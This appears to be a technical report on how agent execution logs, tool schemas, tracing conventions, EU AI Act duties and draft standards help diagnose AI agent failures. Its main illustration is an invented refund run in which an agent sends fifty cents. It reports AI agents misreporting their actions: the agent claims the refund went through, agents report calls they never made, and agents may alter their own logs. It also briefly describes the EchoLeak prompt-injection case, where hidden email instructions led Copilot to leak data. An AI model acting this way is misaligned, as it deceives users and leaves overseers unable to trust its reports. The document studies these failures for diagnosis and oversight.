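# Execution logs and interface specifications for diagnosing AI agent failures

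## What agents record and how their tools are described

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a piece of software, known as a tool, to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. One tool might search for flights, while another might edit a file or refund a customer. The ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold, builds the model's inputs, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents already working on codebases, customer accounts and legal documents, where their mistakes have real consequences.

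An interface specification is a formal description of the calls a tool accepts and the responses it gives. Developers write it before any agent runs, and the model reads it to form its calls, so it affects whether the agent acts correctly. An execution log is the stored record of what the agent system received, did and got back. Investigators use the log to identify which component and which step caused a run to fail, a task researchers call failure attribution. They usually need the specification too, because they can judge a tool call only by comparing it with the description the model had.

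### One turn of the loop

A turn begins when the scaffold assembles the text that the model will read from standing instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions and content from earlier turns. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls this step context assembly. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which builds software for evaluating agents, so he has an interest in the subject. The scaffold may also add memory, retrieved documents and compressed summaries of earlier turns. These summaries can omit a detail that a later tool call needs. The input at turn forty may therefore differ from a full transcript of the first thirty-nine turns.

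The best thing to record here is the assembled input, along with the model's version and settings, because the input is hard to rebuild later. In the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues study, the input comes partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model provider, and the boundaries between these parts are unclear.

Next the model writes its output, often starting with reasoning text, called the chain of thought, followed by a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. A log can hold all of this in raw form, including calls too malformed to run. Kirgis and colleagues emphasize the reasoning because it often shows an agent's intent before its actions do. Some model providers withhold that text or release only a summary, which leaves the log without the part an investigator would most want to read.

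Software then checks the call and runs it. The log can record the request as it left the scaffold, the outcome of the check, the time, and the call's effect, such as a changed database row or a payment. The party that knows the effect tends to be the tool's operator, which is often a different company from the one that runs the agent.

Last, the result goes back to the model. The scaffold may shorten a long result first, so a log should keep both the raw result and the version the model read. Then the next turn starts. A run may take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, and it ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

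### How a tool is described

Most tool descriptions today use JSON, a text format that stores data as named values. Here is a definition for an invented refund tool:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund part or all of a payment.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
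        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "Amount to refund"
      }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The schema, under `inputSchema`, defines the fields, their types and their allowed values in a form that a program can check. A checker with this schema rejects a call that leaves out `payment_id` or gives an amount of "fifty", 49.5 or 0. Each of those calls would be interface misuse, which means a call that breaks the schema.

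Three standards come up again and again in this area:

- JSON Schema is a language for stating what structure, data types and limits a JSON document must satisfy.
- OpenAPI, which the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines, is a standard way to describe a whole web service so that people and programs can use it without seeing its source code.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic announced in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources and tools.

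OpenAPI documents and MCP tool definitions both embed JSON Schema. OpenAPI uses it to describe the data that goes into and out of a service, and MCP uses it for the `inputSchema` above. Developers and their programs consult an OpenAPI document to learn how a service works, while MCP is a live exchange in which an agent's software requests a list of tools and then calls them. A developer can use both by putting an MCP server in front of a service that already has an OpenAPI description.

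*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) explains that a shared protocol is appealing because it reduces the number of connections developers have to build. Three AI applications and three tools need nine custom connections if developers build each pair separately, but only six if everyone builds to one standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls the application the host, the part of it that handles a connection the client, and the program that offers the tools the server. Adoption has been quick, and when the project released its latest version on 28 July 2026, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

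Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two main kinds of message. The client sends `tools/list` and receives definitions like the one above. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and the server returns a result. Servers must validate every input. If a tool has an `outputSchema`, the server must return structured results that fit it, and clients should check that they do.

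Some of what a developer writes in a schema has no effect on which values are accepted. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), an early draft at the internet standards body IETF, separates assertions, which accept or reject a value, from annotations, which only attach information to it. A machine-checkable constraint is a limit written as an assertion, such as `minimum`. The `description` field is an annotation, so a sentence such as "refunds must not exceed $500" there rejects nothing. Under the draft, software should also treat any keyword it does not recognise as an annotation. A developer who mistypes `minimum` as `minumum` therefore sets no limit and may well get no warning, and an invented keyword such as `"unit": "cents"` gives readers information but adds no check.

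### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented example, a customer who paid $120 for an order asks a shop's support agent for $50 back. The agent has the `issue_refund` tool defined above. The tool takes amounts in cents, as payment software often does, but its programmers left that out of the definition. The agent sends an `amount` of 50. The server refunds 50 cents and returns success.

The check passes because 50 is an integer and is at least 1. The correct value, 5000, would also have passed. A stricter checker would not have helped, because Dusseault and colleagues allow a validation keyword to depend only on the schema and the input, and the customer's message is in neither. The agent's call is therefore semantic misuse, meaning that it satisfies the schema but is wrong for the task.

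Suppose the customer complains and an engineer opens the log. The table compares a log that keeps only the agent's outputs with a full trace. A trace is the part of an execution log that covers one run, with its steps in order and linked to each other.

| Point in the run | Log of the agent's outputs | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | absent | "Please refund $50 of my order" |
| Tool definition in the model's input | absent | `amount`: integer, minimum 1, "Amount to refund"; fetched 14:02 |
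| Tool call | `issue_refund`, `amount` 50 | `issue_refund`, `amount` 50; sent 14:05 |
| Schema check | absent | passed |
| Server's response | absent | success, no error |
| Effect in the payment system | absent | $0.50 returned to the card |
| Agent's closing message | "Your refund has gone through." | "Your refund has gone through." |

The engineer cannot tell from the first log which of at least four explanations is correct. The customer may have asked for fifty cents or typed the wrong sum. The specification may have been unclear. The specification may have been clear, but the model ignored the words "in cents". Or the tool may have changed, taking dollars last week and cents today.

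The full trace rules out the first of these, because it includes the request for $50. The unclear specification is now the most likely cause, since the definition gives no unit. But if an earlier tool result in the same trace gave the original payment as 12000, the model failed to use a strong hint about the unit, and reasonable engineers could disagree about how to divide the blame between the model and the specification.

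A change to the tool is harder to rule out. MCP lets a server's list of tools change over time, and a client may keep a copy for as long as the server permits, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a server announce changes to clients that have asked for such notices. The fetch time in the trace shows that the agent used a definition three minutes old. To learn whether that definition was still current at 14:05, the engineer needs the server's version history. The history matters even more if the programmers switched from dollars to cents without updating the definition, because the agent's trace would then contain no sign of the change.

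Better design would have made the mistake less likely. The cheapest repair is to rename the field `amount_cents`. The name goes into the model's input every time, and Bousetouane argues that names, descriptions and schemas work on a model as instructions about how to behave. The checker would still accept 50, however, so this repair depends on the model reading well. A separate `currency` field distinguishes dollars from yen, but on its own it does not distinguish dollars from cents. Combined with a different format for the amount, it does more:

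```json
"amount": {
  "type": "string",
  "pattern": "^[0-9]+\\.[0-9]{2}$",
  "description": "Amount in whole currency units, e.g. 50.00"
},
"currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"] }
```

Now the checker rejects a bare 50, and the model has to write either 50.00 or 0.50. It could still write the wrong one, but the error would be explicit in the value. Yen would need a separate rule because people don't divide it into hundredths. Schema authors can now write such a rule because Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) lets tool schemas use all of the current version of JSON Schema, including conditions that make one field's rules depend on another's value.

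The response needs as much care as the request. If it contains `"refunded": "0.50"` rather than only "success", the model can compare the amount with the customer's message, and the discrepancy is visible in the log. The server could also pause before it acts, using an MCP result type that requests more input before a call is completed. A customer who saw "Refund $0.50?" would probably have objected.

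### Logs, traces, transcripts and the agent's own account

People use the word "log" for several different records, and the refund would look different in each.

Application logs are the oldest kind of log. Programmers add statements to their code that record the events and details they think are worth keeping. The refund service might write `refund ok payment=pay_812 amount=50`. The line is accurate and shows no sign of a problem, but it doesn't link to the conversation that led to the call, and someone reading it months later must already know that the service counts in cents to interpret the amount.

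Each step in a trace carries identifiers that link it to the run and to the step that caused it, even when the steps happen on different companies' machines. The July 2026 version of MCP standardized the names of the fields that carry these identifiers, so a trace can follow a tool call from the application through the server to whatever the server calls in turn. The same version removed the session number that earlier versions attached to every call on a connection. Model Context Protocol now warns that a server can no longer rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. Server operators who used session numbers to group their log lines by run will need the trace identifiers instead. MCP's own logging feature is also being phased out, and its maintainers point developers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such records from many kinds of software.

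A transcript is the readable text of a trace: messages, tool calls, results and, if it was saved, the chain of thought. Most people who investigate a run start with the transcript. It leaves out timings and machine identifiers, and it may leave out what the scaffold did between the steps shown, such as shortening a result.

An agent's own account is good evidence of what the model wrote, but its claims about what happened need to be checked. If the customer asks how much money is on its way, the agent will very likely answer fifty dollars. That answer is false, but it is a natural inference from the agent's input, which contains a request for $50 and a response that reads "success". An agent may also report a tool call it never made, which Bousetouane lists among the results of poor tool descriptions. If scaffold code records each call as it happens, the invented call will not appear in the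 record.

The model writes its chain of thought before acting, so the outcome of the action can't influence it. But the chain of thought is still text that the model produced, and it may not match the computation that led to the tool call.

### Failure without an error

A program raises an error when some code tests for a problem and finds it. Three checks took place during the refund. The schema check covered the form of the call. The server presumably checked the call against its own rules, which allow a fifty-cent refund on a $120 payment. The model checked the response. No component compared what the customer had asked for with what the payment system had done. The result was a silent failure, a call that did not do what the user asked but returned a normal response with no error.

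Real agents make this kind of mistake. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmark logs in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and researchers have since measured silent failures directly in controlled tests. When an agent skips a tool it should have used, there is no call to inspect.

When a server detects a problem, MCP lets it report the error through one of two channels, and the choice affects whether the model sees the message. A protocol error is for a request that is itself broken, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, and the client may handle it without showing it to the model. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can try again. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that the project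 has adopted, describes what can happen when a server uses the wrong channel. A flight-booking tool requires a departure date in the future. Its schema can specify the format of a date but not that the date must be later than today, so a correctly formatted past date passes the schema check and fails in the server's code. When the server reported this as a protocol error, the model never saw the reason. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor would typically send the same request three times, with a date in 2024 each time.

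When a request times out, the agent's software may raise its own error even though the server has completed the refund. An agent that reads this error as a refusal may well send the refund again. The Model Context Protocol therefore calls for developers to make local errors clearly distinguishable from errors sent by the server, and a useful log has to preserve that distinction.

### Why a run may not repeat

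Engineers usually investigate a program's failure by running it again, but an agent may behave differently the second time even if the first input is the same. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word), and software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can diverge at a single token, such as one that determines whether a number is 50 or 5000, and every later step builds on that choice. Developers can have the software always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation. Some may remain because providers process many requests at once, and small rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

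The agent's environment changes as well. Web pages and databases return different results on different days, providers update their models, and agents working in parallel finish in a different order. The order in which a server lists its tools also alters the model's input. MCP recommends a fixed order, though mainly so that clients can reuse stored copies.

Because of this variation, some benchmarks score agents on repeated attempts. Kirgis and colleagues use one such measure, pass^5, on simulated airline customer-service tasks. It credits an agent with a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt succeeds in all five only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

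Replay means running an agent again from a recorded point to test what would have changed the outcome. It needs a log complete enough to restore that point, including the tool results that the model had already read. Each test also has to be repeated, because the agent may act differently from one run to the next. Suppose that the support agent, given the original definition, sends 50 in three runs out of ten and 5000 in the other seven. The engineer renames the field `amount_cents`, replays the run once, and sees 5000. This doesn't show that the new name fixed the problem, because the run had a 70 per cent chance of coming out right without it.

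## What researchers, standards and laws say should be recorded

An engineer can replay the refund run only if someone decided beforehand to save the model's input. That decision has to be made before anyone knows which failure will occur, and different causes leave evidence in different records. For example, if an update caused the model to make more unit errors, the best evidence may be in the developer's change log, and the conversation alone won't show the cause. If that log is lost, investigators can't confirm or rule out the update as the cause.

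Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have each turned this argument into lists of what to record. The lists are reasoned proposals and rules that show what informed people expect an investigation to need. They are not evidence that logging works, because none of the documents behind them reports a test in which investigators with fuller records found more causes than investigators with less complete ones.

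### Matching records to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what to record for agents. Investigators in aviation and other safety-critical fields treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from an organization's practices down to one person's mistake. The paper applies this idea to agents and sorts the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

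System factors are faults in an agent's training data and feedback, learning methods, scaffold, or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). These parts stay the same from one use to the next, so one fault can produce a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. A user's transcript would have contained the flattery but no record of those changes.

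Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent and cover the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice instead, even though its model and scaffold have not changed.

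Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent used what was available to it, and they can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website through the payment company Stripe may overlook code that already does part of the job (observation) or fail to recognize that a subscription means billing the customer every month (understanding). It may write its own form for card numbers when Stripe supplies a safer one (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution). The researchers use "cognitive" as a label for visible faults in behaviour and do not claim that a model thinks as a person does.

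They then match each kind of record to the causes it can help to test. These are their main pairings:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | yes | | |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside information | | yes | |
| Logs of the scaffold's components | yes | | |
| Model's reasoning, responses and actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Timestamps and identifiers | yes | yes | yes |
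| System documentation and change logs | yes | | |
| Tool versions, instructions, state and errors | | yes | |

The pairings are a sensible guide to where to look first, but they are too simple for choosing between causes. A misunderstanding is a mismatch between an agent's action and the information it had, so testing for one requires records from several rows, not only those marked in the last column.

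The recommended records for tools include, besides the call itself, any instructions the agent received for using the tool, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The activity log already contains much of this, but not all. For example, a browsing agent's log may consist of page snapshots, which will not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Where a tool's documentation is public, an incident report can link to an archived copy from the time of the incident. Such a copy would have helped the refund engineer, who needed to know which definition was current at 14:05.

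Ezell and colleagues work through one case, EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside security researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, the team could tell that the scaffold had neither caught the malicious text nor blocked the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or had recognized it as an outsider's command and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first fault but do little about the second. To find out which fault occurred, they would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and a change log for Microsoft's defences. They did not have these records, so the case shows what could not be diagnosed without them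 but does not prove that having them would have settled the question.

### Who holds the evidence

Public databases of AI incidents mostly cannot supply such records. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, and other databases rely on voluntary reports. According to Ezell and colleagues, these databases lack activity logs, and therefore transcripts, as well as system details and information about tools. Their data is enough to count incidents by sector or type of harm, but seldom enough to explain one. Two crashes of the same model of autonomous vehicle can end up in one category even if one followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. The AI Incident Database attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", but better records might show whether the instructions given to human raters during training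 were at fault.

Developers have far better evidence about their own systems than outsiders do. For example, a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation number, which lets the company find the matching logs. But developers publish little of their analysis, follow no common method, and have little incentive to share findings that embarrass them. Governments could require disclosure, and some have begun to. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called on developers to provide a root cause analysis of serious incidents, but it did not describe how to conduct one or which records to use.

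Two of the three researchers had earlier worked on a broader proposal for helping society know where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that let a website or another agent recognize which agent it is dealing with. It is mainly about overseeing agents in general, and diagnosing single failures is only a part of that. It also notes that the company operating an agent can generally see all its outputs, while a tool's provider sees only the requests to its own service. An agent may also start other agents, and the researchers knew of no way to determine when it had. The paper calls for more study of these measures and their side effects before anyone adopts them.

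### The fields in a tool-call record

Even companies that are willing to share records gain little if every scaffold names its fields differently. OpenTelemetry, the open standard to which the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol now direct developers, includes conventions for generative AI that give common names to the usual items. It records each operation as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and identifiers that link it to the rest of the trace. Under the conventions as they stood at the end of 2025, a span for the refund might contain:

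```text
span name                    execute_tool issue_refund
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name             issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_812
gen_ai.tool.description      Refund part or all of a payment.

Only if the developer opts in:
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"payment_id": "pay_812", "amount": 50}
gen_ai.tool.call.result      {"status": "success"}
```

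Another field, `error.type`, appears when the operation fails. The refund raised no error, so with default settings the engineer would learn that the agent called `issue_refund` and that the call ended normally, but would not see the number 50.

The same default applies to the model's side of the exchange. The conventions have fields for system instructions, input messages, output messages and tool definitions, but software that follows the conventions should leave these fields empty unless a developer turns them on. Prompts and outputs often contain personal data and can be very large. A developer who wants to record them can write them into the span, or limit who can read them by storing them in a separate system and putting only a reference in the span. The default is reasonable for monitoring speed and cost but poor for diagnosis, and a team may discover the setting only after its first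 serious failure.

At the end of 2025, the project labeled the conventions "Development", which means that names and rules could still change in ways that break existing software. An operator who compares logs over a long period should therefore record which version of the conventions each log follows.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses the law lists, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or deciding on access to education. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be classed as high-risk, but a shop's refund agent very likely would not.

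Article 12 is about how providers build a system. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that sells advice on compliance, lists the three purposes of these logs:

- detecting situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
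- helping the provider monitor the system after it has gone on sale;
- helping the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

The article does not specify which events serve those purposes. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. That list covers the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention prompts, tool calls or chain of thought.

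Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. The words "under their control" matter for agents because the record of what a payment system actually did may belong to a third company, and these three articles don't separately require that company to keep it.

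None of this is binding yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to start in August 2026, and many web pages still give that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Two logging standards in draft

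Because Article 12 is so general, providers will look to technical standards for the details. Two are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard written to fit the AI Act. The consultant Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one refers to it and connects it to the law. On 5 June 2026 he reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment on a draft.

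ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of ISO/IEC 24970 sent out for voting in November 2025, sorts the triggers for a log entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Triggers from operation include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and user requests and their outcomes. Triggers from automated monitoring include unwanted bias and drift in the model's behaviour. Providers choose which events to log according to risk, and must justify that choice in their technical documentation, along with any limits they set for privacy or storage reasons. They must also document how the system handles logging failures, such as when the log's memory is full.

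The draft's guidance on what an entry should contain concentrates on visible errors. VDE lists error codes, messages, severity and impact, then how the error was handled: the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, notice to the user, escalation and recovery. A silent failure produces none of these. The refund would still trigger entries for the user's request and its outcome, but these would reveal the problem only if they included the two amounts. The draft's introduction seems to acknowledge this difficulty, saying that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

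The ISO/IEC draft also requires less than its title may suggest. It recommends timestamps but does not require them, since the wording is "should be timestamped" and standards use "shall" for requirements. It requires logging functions to make it possible to trace connections between events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. It sets no fixed format, and its annex gives only an example of a data structure, so two companies could both comply and still produce logs that no single program can read.

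prEN 18229-1, part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, repeats the purposes in Article 12 and adds rules for choosing events, reassessing the choice over time, and protecting and storing the logs. Two of its definitions matter for agents. An event includes an expected change that does not occur. This is a useful idea for silent failures, because it gives a provider grounds to log that a refund of $50 never arrived, or that an agent never called a tool it should have used.

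The definition of traceability is narrower. For the purposes of Article 12, it means that a provider or an authority can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The refund agent would pass that test even though it sent the customer fifty cents, because it was the right version and was doing the job its developers built it for. A log can therefore meet the definition without showing why a failure happened.

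The timetable is also uncertain. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to make the standards supporting the Act available by the last quarter of 2026. However, catalogue entries for the two logging standards give publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, providers will have about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must also review each finished standard against the Act. Providers who follow a standard can claim a presumption of conformity only after a reference to it appears in the EU's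 Official Journal. This presumption means that authorities presume the provider has met the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Protecting a log against later changes

A company that fears blame, or an intruder who wants to hide, may alter a log after the event. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a record format for agents that makes such changes detectable by hash chaining. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. A change to the data, even of one character, produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same one. In a hash chain, every record includes the hash of the record before it:

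```text
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N-1))
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Before hashing, the software writes each record in a standard layout, so that two programs compute the same result from the same content. Here is the refund as a chain of three records, in readable text and with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record |
|---|---|---|
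| 1 | Customer's request: "Please refund $50 of my order" | none |
| 2 | Tool call: `issue_refund`, `amount` 50 | `3fa1` |
| 3 | Server's response: success | `9c07` |

Suppose an employee later changes the amount in record 2 to 5000, so that the agent appears to have asked for the right sum. The hash of record 2 is now `d218`, which does not match the `9c07` in record 3, and a checking program reports a break. A more careful employee would also replace `9c07` with `d218`. The chain would then pass the check, because record 3 is the last one and no later record contains its hash. In a chain of a thousand records, the employee would have to update the hash stored in every record after the changed one, which a computer can do in moments.

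The protection therefore depends on something the employee cannot reach, such as a digital signature made with a key the employee does not have or a copy of the final hash held by an outsider. Sharif includes both as optional measures.

Hash chaining also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the scaffold sent 50 and recorded 5000, every hash would still match. A recorder can also write a false entry without anyone intending it. In Sharif's format, "success" means that the action completed as intended, but a recorder that sees only the server's response would write "success" for the fifty-cent refund. Sharif accepts that an agent could omit or alter records it writes itself, so he recommends having a separate component write them, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. He argues that this component has no incentive to falsify anything, but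 its owner might, since the gateway often belongs to the company that would be blamed. Falsified records came up again in the investigation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The proposal's rule on timing is more useful for diagnosis. It requires a high-risk system to write one record before it moves money or changes something outside itself, and another afterwards. If the agent crashes after sending a refund but before receiving a response, the earlier record still shows that it was authorized to send one.

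The format seriously hampers the search for a cause because records must contain only hashes of inputs, outputs, tool-call arguments and the model's reasoning, not the raw data. The refund engineer would find a 64-character string in place of the amount. The engineer could guess 50, hash it and compare the two hashes, but could not read the amount directly. An outsider could test guesses in the same way, so hashing gives short, predictable data less privacy than the draft implies. To debug an agent, an operator has to keep the raw data in a separate system, and the investigation will then depend on that system.

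The proposal has little official standing. It is an individual draft by a single author, Sharif of the company CyberSecAI, dated 19 August 2026 and posted with the IETF. No IETF working group is listed on it, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The label "Standards Track" gives the status Sharif intends for it. Its account of the law and of other standards is unreliable. Sharif describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, although both are about logging. He also says the high-risk duties start in August 2026, although the Omnibus had changed that date some weeks before the draft.

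### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A complete log of a support agent includes customers' names, their purchases and whatever else they typed. To protect customers' privacy, Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include only a redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing about a user. The developer would keep the complete log and show it to investigators if the incident justified a closer look. This works well when the personal details are incidental, like the customer's name in the refund case, but badly when they are part of the evidence. In an attack like EchoLeak, the hidden instructions are inside someone's email, so redacting the email may remove the cause of the failure along with the private information.

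European data protection law gives people a right, within limits, to have their data erased, but erasing one record breaks a hash chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a tombstone, which states when and why someone deleted the original and preserves its hash, so that the checking program can accept the gap. But if the program accepts every tombstone, an employee could use one to cover up an improper deletion, so someone has to keep separate proof that the person concerned asked for the erasure.

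How long to keep logs is harder to settle. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected policy violations. They similarly recommend a standard initial period that developers extend if an incident needs investigation. They also recommend keeping logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. Under the 30-day default, the logs would already be deleted if a customer noticed the missing $49.50 on a card statement and complained on day 40.

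Some harms take much longer to appear. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias may become visible only across many decisions made over a long period. In prEN 18229-1, CEN requires that where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. That is a better principle than a fixed number of days, but it is hard to turn into a deletion date because nobody knows in advance when an unnoticed harm will be discovered.

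OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which they do not store inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues concede that a thorough investigation may then be impossible, but argue that strict conditions for approval could at least reduce misuse. Such conditions would do little about ordinary mistakes, since a well-vetted shop can still have a badly described refund tool. However, the agreements cover only the model provider's copy. The shop's own scaffold builds every input and receives every output, so the shop can keep a log under its own rules, though the log will lack any reasoning text that the provider withholds.

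Another valid objection is that full logs take a lot of storage, partly because an agent's input at each turn usually repeats the earlier turns. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 100 turns produces 200,000 tokens of new text, but a log that stores the full input at every turn holds about 10 million, or about fifty times as much. Developers can avoid most of this duplication by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces went into each input. Logging also uses computing power, and ISO/IEC acknowledges in its draft that it can slow a system down. This is one reason the draft has providers choose which events to log based on risk instead of recording everything. However, a provider may leave out an event that an investigator later needs, and researchers have since measured the effect of missing inputs.

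Developers' strongest objection is trade secrecy, because finding a system factor may require the scaffold's code, the training history or the model itself. Ezell and colleagues propose tiers of access. The public would get redacted reports, while investigators of a serious incident could examine the system, with the model version that was running at the time, at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. As a partial precedent, the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The researchers also acknowledge that regulators may lack the expertise to understand what they find, and that secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the regulators' conclusions. They suggest partial publication or regular reports on trends, and note that no secure system yet exists for sharing such incident records between organizations.

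## Tests of how interface specifications affect agents' calls

The advice on logging is based mostly on reasoning. Interface specifications are easier to test, because anyone can audit published specifications, and a researcher can change one, give both versions to the same model and compare the calls.

A specification can give the model the information it needs to choose a correct value, and it can let a program reject a wrong one. JSON Schema's `enum` keyword, which lists the allowed values of a field, does both, while a sentence in a description can only inform the model. Some of the experiments change the information and the checking at the same time, which makes it hard to know which one produced the result.

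### What published specifications leave out

The largest audit, *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), examined 721,320 parameters (the individual values a caller can send) in 2,501 OpenAPI documents from a public directory. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a machine-checkable constraint: 7.5% had a list of allowed values, 6.6% a required pattern or format, and 1.1% a numeric limit.

Not all of the other 84.8% are defects, because some fields, such as a person's name, have no list of valid values to declare. A clearer sign of a defect is a limit that appears in the description but not in the schema. A cautious text-matching search found at least one such limit in 40.1% of the documents. These limits affect at most 2.4% of parameters, but many documents contain one because the documents average about 288 parameters each. The search could not find unwritten rules that a server enforces,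 and 29.4% of the parameters had no description.

The team ran the same audit on 469 endpoints (single operations of a web service, such as a people search) that agents can reach through Monid, a platform that offers many companies' data services in one format. Of these endpoints' parameters, 2.4% had a set of allowed words that was described only in prose, compared with 0.3% in the public documents. The researchers suggest this is because software generates many public documents from source code and copies each list of allowed words into the schema, while people who write for agents tend to explain the allowed words in a sentence. If they are right, this defect is more common in tools written for agents.

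All four researchers work for Monid, whose platform they used. Monid checks calls against schemas before passing them on, so it has an interest in results that favour such checks. The researchers disclose the connection in the paper, and they published their code, their data and an identifier for every call.

Defects in OpenAPI documents reach agents because many MCP servers pass calls on to an existing web service. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) studied 116 official servers from companies that already had a documented REST service. They found that 88.6% of the servers relied on that service for some or all of their tools. They class 92% as bare wrappers, which forward the call and return the answer with little added logic.

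The team automatically generated MCP tools from 80 OpenAPI documents to test whether such documents are good enough to build on. Of the tools they sampled, 76% worked, rising to 94.2% after software repaired the documents. Many failures therefore came from the documents and could be fixed without changing the service. But as Li and colleagues point out, the test used only valid inputs. It measured how often correct calls succeeded, not how servers handle incorrect ones.

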